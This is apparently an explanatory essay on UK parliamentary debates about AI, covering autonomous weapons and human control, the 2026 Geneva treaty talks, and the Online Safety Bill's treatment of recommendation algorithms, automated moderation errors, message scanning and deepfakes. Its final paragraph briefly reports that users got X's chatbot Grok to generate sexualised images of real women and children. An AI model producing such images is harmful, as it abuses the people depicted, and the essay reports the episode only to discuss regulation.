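The Bishop of Oxford based his argument on a principle from the 2018 Lords committee, that AI should never have "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". He called for a United Nations treaty to limit "killer robots of all kinds". Lord Parkinson, replying for the government, said the coming policy would update its position on these weapons and that the UK was working at the UN on norms for their use. He did not offer to support a ban. Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke last, focused more on what the armed forces would do. He thought the ministry might produce "some splendid principles of which we will all approve", while the public worried about "what is actually happening on the ground", according to Parallel Parliament.

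### Questions after publication

Neither House appears to have debated the strategy in 2022, and the government said little in reply to the few oral questions on autonomous weapons. Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Lord Sentamu and Baroness Evans of Bowes Park* (2022) records that on 4 July Lord Sentamu, a former Archbishop of York, asked what the government was doing to create a treaty on such weapons. Baroness Evans, the Leader of the Lords, agreed that countries needed to work together on the world's problems but did not mention a treaty.

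Two weeks later, the Conservative MP Andrew Murrison asked what military doctrine should govern autonomous weapons. James Heappey, the armed forces minister, did not mention doctrine. He said that autonomy was "increasingly the key to the successful generation of overwhelming force" and might make the force more lethal without adding people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2022). A peer asked in writing whether Heappey's remarks were consistent with the policy on human involvement. Goldie answered on 20 September that people would remain essential because they "are good at doing the right things", according to Parallel Parliament.

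The Bishop of Oxford got more detailed answers by submitting written questions about the policy statement. He asked for an assurance that a human would supervise British weapons whenever they might decide "to take a human life". Parallel Parliament dates the question to 21 July and Goldie's reply to 4 August, during the summer recess, but *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022), a page from Church in Parliament, dates that reply and two others to 5 September.

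Goldie did not give him the assurance. She said that "in certain cases" the armed forces could exert rigorous control "without always requiring some form of real-time human supervision", and repeated the example of the ship. She added that a human would always be responsible and that the ministry would have to explain how that person exercised control. This was consistent with her earlier answers. When a peer asked her in November 2021 to promise human oversight of every decision to use lethal force, she replied that "it is not possible to transfer accountability to a machine" (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

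But her example, a system that shoots down missiles, did not really answer the Bishop's question about decisions to kill people. She left open whether a British weapon might one day attack people under limits set in advance, with nobody supervising it.

The Bishop also asked about the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had called in May 2021 for a rule against using autonomous weapons to target people. Goldie said ministers were "very aware" of such concerns but preferred to develop international norms and a "compendium of good practice" covering each stage of a weapon's life. A ban on targeting people would still have let the ship defend itself against missiles, so the ministry could have accepted one and kept the use it gave as its main example.

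### Whether limits set in advance are control

The ministry's argument is stronger than it may first appear, because soldiers have long used weapons that they cannot control after firing. A gunner cannot call back a shell, but he chose the target. He is in control because he knows roughly what the shell will hit.

How well a commander can predict what an autonomous weapon will attack depends on the limits set for it. Very few things fly towards a warship at five times the speed of sound, so a crew whose system fires only at such objects can predict its targets fairly well. If a commander sends drones over a town for six hours to attack any vehicle that looks like a rocket launcher, the commander has also set limits in advance, but what the drones destroy will depend on which vehicles pass and how well the software recognises them. The software might mistake a fire engine with a ladder on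 its roof for a rocket launcher.

The Lords committee that later examined the subject discussed this difference. One member suggested to General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, that a system used only for a ship's self-defence could have "almost full autonomy", according to a UK Parliament transcript. For more general uses, the member said, there was still a question about how much human control to retain.

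Limits set in advance can therefore amount to real control if they are narrow enough, but the policy statement set no maximum area or length of time. It also did not restrict this form of control to weapons that attack objects. The ministry's lawyers might well have rejected the drones over the town, but the published policy did not guarantee that they would.

### Whether a ban needs a definition

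In his last question, the Bishop cited the ministry's statement that weapons without context-appropriate human involvement were "not acceptable" and asked whether it would support a treaty to prohibit them and regulate other autonomous weapons. Goldie said it would not. She said international humanitarian law already provided a "robust, principle-based framework" for all weapons. Because countries did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, she argued, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", which would be hard to apply and could interfere with legitimate research.

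The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs members on scientific subjects, reported in October that people used key terms inconsistently and had no agreed definition of "autonomy" (*Automation in Military Operations*, 2022). The ministry could accept a vague phrase in its own policy because it would decide what the phrase meant. In a treaty, however, each government might interpret the same words to permit its own weapons and forbid its rivals'.

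That is a good reason not to sign a badly drafted treaty, but a weaker one for opposing negotiations, since governments usually settle definitions by negotiating. Governments may also have reasons to avoid settling a definition. The academic Tom Watts later told the Lords committee that defining these weapons had become "increasingly politicised", with different groups favouring definitions that suited their interests (Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). In its policy statement, the ministry itself had wanted countries to agree on the characteristics that would make it impossible for a weapon to comply with humanitarian law. A treaty could have prohibited weapons with those characteristics without defining every degree of autonomy.

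### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In 2023 the Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. Lord Lisvane chaired it, and Browne and Clement-Jones were members. The AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) records that James Cartlidge, by then the minister for defence procurement, gave evidence at its thirteenth session, on 7 September. Drone Wars' *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023) reports that Browne had earlier questioned Mariarosaria Taddeo, a member of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, about the panel's membership.

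The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, it wanted the ministry to put "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice and to give Parliament a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons. It called for human control throughout a weapon's life, especially over the decision to deploy it, but did not insist that a person approve every attack, a position closer to Goldie's than to the Bishop's. It agreed with the critics on definitions, and thought the government could and should adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon.

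Ministers declined to adopt one. In their reply of 21 February 2024, they said the committee's call for caution "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". In *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), the campaign group Drone Wars found little new in the reply. Peers debated the committee's report in April 2024.

MPs had similar trouble finding out what the ministry was doing. A sub-committee of the Commons Defence Committee, whose members included Quin, took evidence on military AI in March 2024. Its chair, Emma Lewell-Buck, later said "we still do not have a clear picture" of the ministry's work on AI, in an exchange reproduced in Lewis's *Defence Ministry Defence Artificial Intelligence*.

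### The treaty talks of November 2026

The change of government in 2024 did not bring a clear commitment to a treaty. In June 2025 a Labour backbencher asked Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. Pollard replied that the UK would always comply with humanitarian law and was taking part in UN talks, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A year later the Conservative peer Baroness Helic pressed ministers on what they were doing to build international controls. She warned that autonomous weapons might matter as much as nuclear weapons while being cheaper and harder to contain, according to UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026).

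The talks Pollard mentioned take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which the ministry had called its "primary avenue" for discussion in 2022. The convention's members include the United States, Russia and China, whose support would make a treaty much more effective. But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Other countries had avoided this problem by negotiating treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the convention, and Britain joined both.

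In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. By midweek 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia objected, and an all-night session failed to change its position, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the meeting settled on a compromise that gives countries two more years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional.

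## What the law should demand of social media algorithms

In June 2022 a committee of 17 MPs spent about 26 hours going through the Online Safety Bill line by line, far longer than either House spent debating AI policy that year. The bill concerned AI in two ways. It treated recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts each person sees on social media, as a possible source of harm. It also relied on automated detection, because the largest platforms carry far too many posts for people to check. MPs of all parties wanted to protect children and remove illegal material, but they disagreed about whether the law should focus on the design of platforms or on particular kinds of post, and about how much lawful speech the software would remove by mistake.

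### What the bill required

The bill gave enforcement to Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecoms. The government estimated that about 25,100 platforms would have duties under the bill.

Clause 8 of the 2022 bill required each platform to assess the risk that its users would come across illegal content, taking account of its algorithms and of how quickly and widely posts could spread. Clause 9 required proportionate steps to reduce that risk, which could include changing the algorithms. For "priority" offences, such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and harassment, platforms had to try to prevent people from seeing the content at all. Clauses 10 and 11 set similar duties to protect children, which also covered some lawful material. Clauses 12 and 13 dealt with lawful content that might harm adults and applied only to the largest platforms.

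Ofcom would write codes of practice. Chris Philp, the minister in charge of the bill until July, said at second reading on 19 April that platforms could meet their duties without following the codes, but that the duties were mandatory, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). Ofcom could demand information, fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global turnover, whichever was higher, and, as a last resort, block a site in the UK.

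### Systems or content

Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow culture secretary, supported the bill but thought it had the wrong focus. She wanted the law to "go after the business models, systems and policies that drive the impact" of harmful posts, according to Parallel Parliament. Platforms earn more when people spend longer on them, so their algorithms favour whatever holds attention, including abuse and false stories. A racist post does much more harm when an algorithm shows it to a million people than when nobody reads it. Powell also pointed out that hundreds of people can make someone's life miserable with posts that are each too mild to break a rule, which a platform will miss if it checks posts one at a time.

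She thought her approach would also help with free speech. Platforms can control how far posts spread, though not what people write, and a law about spread might avoid long arguments over which opinions count as harmful.

Ministers said that the bill already did what Powell wanted. Damian Collins, a Conservative who had chaired the joint committee on the draft bill, agreed with her that a law that did not cover systems would fail, but told her that "the algorithms are within scope". His example was a teenage girl whose TikTok "For You" feed recommended posts promoting self-harm. Ofcom could examine the feed as well as the posts, according to Parallel Parliament. Philp agreed, citing the duties to assess risk and prevent harm. On 5 December, after briefly serving as the minister, Collins told MPs that they were "principally regulating the algorithms and artificial intelligence that drive the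 recommendation tools".

Collins was right about the text, which required platforms to consider their algorithms in every risk assessment. But each of the main safety duties was tied to a category of content, and platforms had no general duty to stop rewarding outrage. Powell's alternative would still have needed some definitions, because Ofcom could not have decided that a feed was causing harm without some idea of which posts, or which effects on people, were harmful. Her approach works best for changes that require no judgment about content, such as limiting how often people can forward a message or stopping videos from playing automatically.

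Some of the amendments for the report stage on 12 July were of this kind. One would have made platforms reduce the harm that "habit-forming features" did to children, including notifications and the "algorithmic serving of content", according to Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). Another would have told ministers and Ofcom to favour designs that stop harmful posts from spreading widely, rather than removing the posts afterwards. Neither became part of the bill in 2022. The government had already rejected all the opposition's amendments in committee, although Philp often said he "had sympathy" with them, according to *What's next?* (Woods, Perrin and colleagues, 2022), a review for the charity Carnegie UK. Parliament adopted weaker versions of both ideas in 2023. The final Act says that services should be "safe by design", and platforms must assess features that affect how much time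 children spend on them.

In December the Conservative MP John Penrose proposed two new clauses on false information. One, which did not become law, would have placed a "duty of balance" on platforms that select or prioritise material.

David Davis, a Conservative who described himself as normally a deregulator, also came to accept the idea of rules for algorithms. On 5 December he suggested that a future law might forbid companies to use certain kinds of content as clickbait. He thought "AI-generated" was the wrong term for recommendations, because people had written the algorithms to maximise revenue. But the large platforms train their recommendation systems on users' behaviour, so Collins had reason to call them AI.

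### The fear of automated removal

Davis had much more serious doubts about using algorithms to find and remove posts. In July he warned that the bill could become "the biggest accidental curtailment of free speech in modern history", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 3 David Davis contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023*. He argued that companies would remove posts when in doubt, because they risked a huge fine for leaving up an illegal post and much less for removing a lawful one.

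An automated system had taken down a speech he gave against vaccine passports, and the company restored it 24 hours later.

*Submission to Parliament on Online Safety Bill* (2022), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, argued that software would make such mistakes because many offences depend on context and intent, which an algorithm cannot reliably judge from a post. A threat may be a joke between friends, and a journalist may quote a terrorist to report on him. The bill also required companies to act on content they "reasonably consider" illegal, without having to give the user evidence. The group objected most strongly to checking posts before they appeared, which it regarded as censorship.

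In published evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, one witness called moderation by algorithm "a very blunt instrument" and noted that Google had admitted its algorithms were poor at understanding context.

Open Rights Group also pointed out that platforms can restrict a post without deleting it, by setting the recommendation algorithm to show it to fewer people. The author may never find out. This weakens Powell's argument that regulating systems would protect free speech, because a change to the system can silence people too.

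Ministers answered that platforms were already removing lawful speech. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, complained at second reading that "unelected tech executives" decided who could speak, often inconsistently. Under the bill, users would have a right to appeal to the platform, and large platforms would have to take particular care with journalism and political debate. Without the bill, she argued, companies could go on silencing people with no explanation. Davis's speech was removed before the bill existed, so his experience supports her argument as well as his own.

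But an appeal comes after the removal, and many people will not bother to make one. So the strength of the critics' case depends a good deal on how often the software makes mistakes.

### How an accurate filter can be mostly wrong

Suppose people publish 10 million posts in a day on a hypothetical platform, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are illegal. A filter catches 99% of the illegal posts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

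The filter will flag 9,900 illegal posts. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,990,000 lawful posts, or 99,900. About 91% of the 109,800 flagged posts will therefore be lawful. The filter is accurate about any given post, but lawful posts so outnumber illegal ones that even a small error rate makes most of the flags wrong.

A company could make the filter stricter, so that it flags a post only when it is more confident. Suppose it then catches 90% of the illegal posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

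| | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Illegal posts caught | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Illegal posts missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lawful posts flagged | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 91% | 53% |

The stricter filter spares nearly 90,000 lawful posts but misses ten times as many illegal ones as the first filter. A company worried about fines would probably prefer the first, as Davis feared.

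The company could also have people review the flags before it removes anything. At 30 seconds a post, checking all 109,800 flagged posts from a single day would take 915 hours, or an eight-hour shift for about 114 people. If the reviewers wrongly confirmed the flags on 5% of the lawful posts, the company would still remove about 5,000 of them. Review would greatly reduce wrongful removals, but illegal posts would stay up until they were reviewed unless the company hid every flagged post in the meantime.

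The figures would be better for some kinds of content, such as known images of child abuse. Companies find these by comparing a digital fingerprint of each upload with a database, which produces far fewer errors than guessing whether a sentence is harassment. The bill covered both kinds of content. Collins told MPs in July that there were priority areas where a company "must proactively look" for illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Corrections* (2022). On a large platform, that means using software.

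### Scanning private messages

Ofcom could also order companies to scan content under the bill. Clause 104, which the government replaced with a broader version on 5 December, let Ofcom require a platform to use "accredited technology" if it thought this necessary and proportionate. An order could cover public posts for both terrorism and child sexual abuse, but private messages only for child sexual abuse. The new version also let Ofcom require a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology. The company could use the technology alone or with human moderators, according to Streetguide's *Online Safety Bill* (2022), and Ofcom had to send a warning first.

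The case for this power was strong. Alex Davies-Jones, for Labour, told the committee in June that 12 million of Facebook's 18.4 million child sexual abuse reports in 2019 concerned private channels, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (Fifth sitting)* (2022). Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party (SNP) wanted to be sure the bill would not accidentally stop companies using AI to find child sexual abuse material in messages.

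Paul Scully, who was technology minister by December, promised a rigorous assessment to make sure tools were "highly accurate" before Ofcom ordered anyone to use them. That would reduce false alarms from tools used under these orders, but a platform could still choose a much less accurate filter to meet its ordinary duties.

Only the sender and recipient can read a message protected by end-to-end encryption. Davis asked what would happen if nobody could scan such messages without weakening the encryption. Scully replied that the clause allowed Ofcom to order scanning only for terrorism and child abuse material. This did not answer the question, because a company has to examine everyone's messages to find the few that are illegal. Collins said nobody was asking companies to end encryption, and that they could give the police other information, such as which websites people visited before sending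 a message. But giving the police that information would not be scanning for abuse images, as Ofcom could require.

The Commons agreed the new clause that day, according to Deloitte (2022). A July proposal to protect end-to-end encryption outright did not become law. In September 2023 Lord Parkinson, the minister in the Lords, said Ofcom could issue an order only where scanning was "technically feasible", but the government kept the power.

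### The end of "legal but harmful"

The most disputed part of the bill in 2022 was dropped before the end of the year. Under clauses 12 and 13, ministers would have listed kinds of lawful content that could seriously harm adults. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risk from each kind, say in their terms of service how they would treat it, and apply those terms consistently. They could have removed the content, restricted access to it or recommended it less.

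Philp insisted that platforms could also leave lawful content alone. "We are not compelling social media firms to remove content," he said in April. Davis accepted in July that the bill did not require removal, but he thought platforms would feel pressure to remove the content anyway. The government's impact assessment listed a reduction in such content as one test of whether the policy had worked. The bill was hard to defend as neutral about lawful speech if ministers hoped to see less of it.

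In late November the government, now under Rishi Sunak, said it would drop these duties. SCL's *DCMS announces Online Safety Bill to return, with some amendments* (2022) explains that critics had argued the duties created "a quasi-legal category of speech". Scully described the replacement as a "triple shield" for adults. Platforms would have to remove illegal content, remove whatever their own terms prohibited, and give adults tools to avoid some kinds of lawful content. The duties to protect children remained.

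Davis was grateful for the change, but Powell called it "a major weakening" and said that platforms could rewrite their terms whenever they liked, as Twitter had just done under Elon Musk. John Nicolson of the SNP said that many adults were vulnerable too, and that an on/off switch for harmful content was a poor substitute. Labour's Margaret Hodge, who is Jewish, gave an example of content the bill might miss. She said that people who wanted to avoid breaking the law would not write that they wanted to kill all Jews, but they did write "I want to harm all globalists." Scully replied that the bill was not "a silver bullet".

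MPs also cited Molly Russell, who died at 14 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. Her father had said that at least three quarters of it was legal. Her case was a powerful argument for regulating recommendations, but a weaker one for these duties because they concerned adults.

The government sent the affected clauses to a second committee, which first met on 13 December, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2022). Labour opposed this as a further delay.

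Removing the duties answered the objection that ministers would draw up lists of undesirable opinions. It did much less to prevent automated mistakes, because platforms still had to find illegal posts and now had to enforce their own rules more consistently, probably with the same software. The change also removed the risk assessment that would have made the largest platforms examine how their algorithms spread harmful but lawful content to adults. The bill therefore regulated systems less in December than it had in April, when Powell asked for more regulation of this kind.

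### Deepfakes and chatbots

MPs foresaw some of the harm that people would do with AI-generated content. On 7 June Davies-Jones complained that the bill "fails to consider how technologies such as artificial intelligence will sit within the framework". She described DeepNude, a defunct app that used a neural network to turn ordinary photographs of women into realistic nude images, and thought such technology could take over pornography.

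In July the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended making it a crime to share deepfake pornography without consent, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Online Safety Bill amendments to criminalise deepfakes and downblousing*. (A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI.) Maria Miller, a Conservative who had campaigned on the subject for years, proposed new clauses on intimate images. She told MPs on 5 December that the government was inclined to listen to six of her seven amendments, according to UKPOL, an archive of political speeches. The same day, Scully promised to criminalise sharing "manufactured intimate images".

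Luke Evans, who would read out his ChatGPT speech two weeks later, asked about an industry standard that records where an image came from. The Speaker warned that questions were straying outside the scope of the debate, and Scully did not discuss the idea.

Chatbots came up only once that day, five days after the release of ChatGPT. Aaron Bell, a Conservative, said he had just asked OpenAI's website to write a speech in favour of the bill and that the result was "not bad". He warned that "people are going to be increasingly scammed by AI" and wanted a bill that could adapt. But the bill mainly covered what users post for other users to see, and someone talking to a chatbot may be the only person who sees its replies.

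The bill became the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023. Since January 2024 it has been a crime in England and Wales to share an intimate image of someone, including a deepfake, without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence, from February 2026, to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without their consent or to ask someone else to create one. Since July 2025, Ofcom has also expected platforms that pose a risk to children to stop their algorithms from recommending the most harmful content to children.

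Chatbots have been harder to fit into the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other on the same service, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that does none of these falls outside the Act, even if its advice is harmful. When MPs debated repealing the Act in December 2025, one speaker argued that the opportunities for "harm, hate and illegality" had outgrown the earlier law, according to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Act 2023 repeal*.

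A few weeks later, users of Musk's platform, by then called X, got its chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It could do so because people were sharing the images on a social media platform, but it said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created them. In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.
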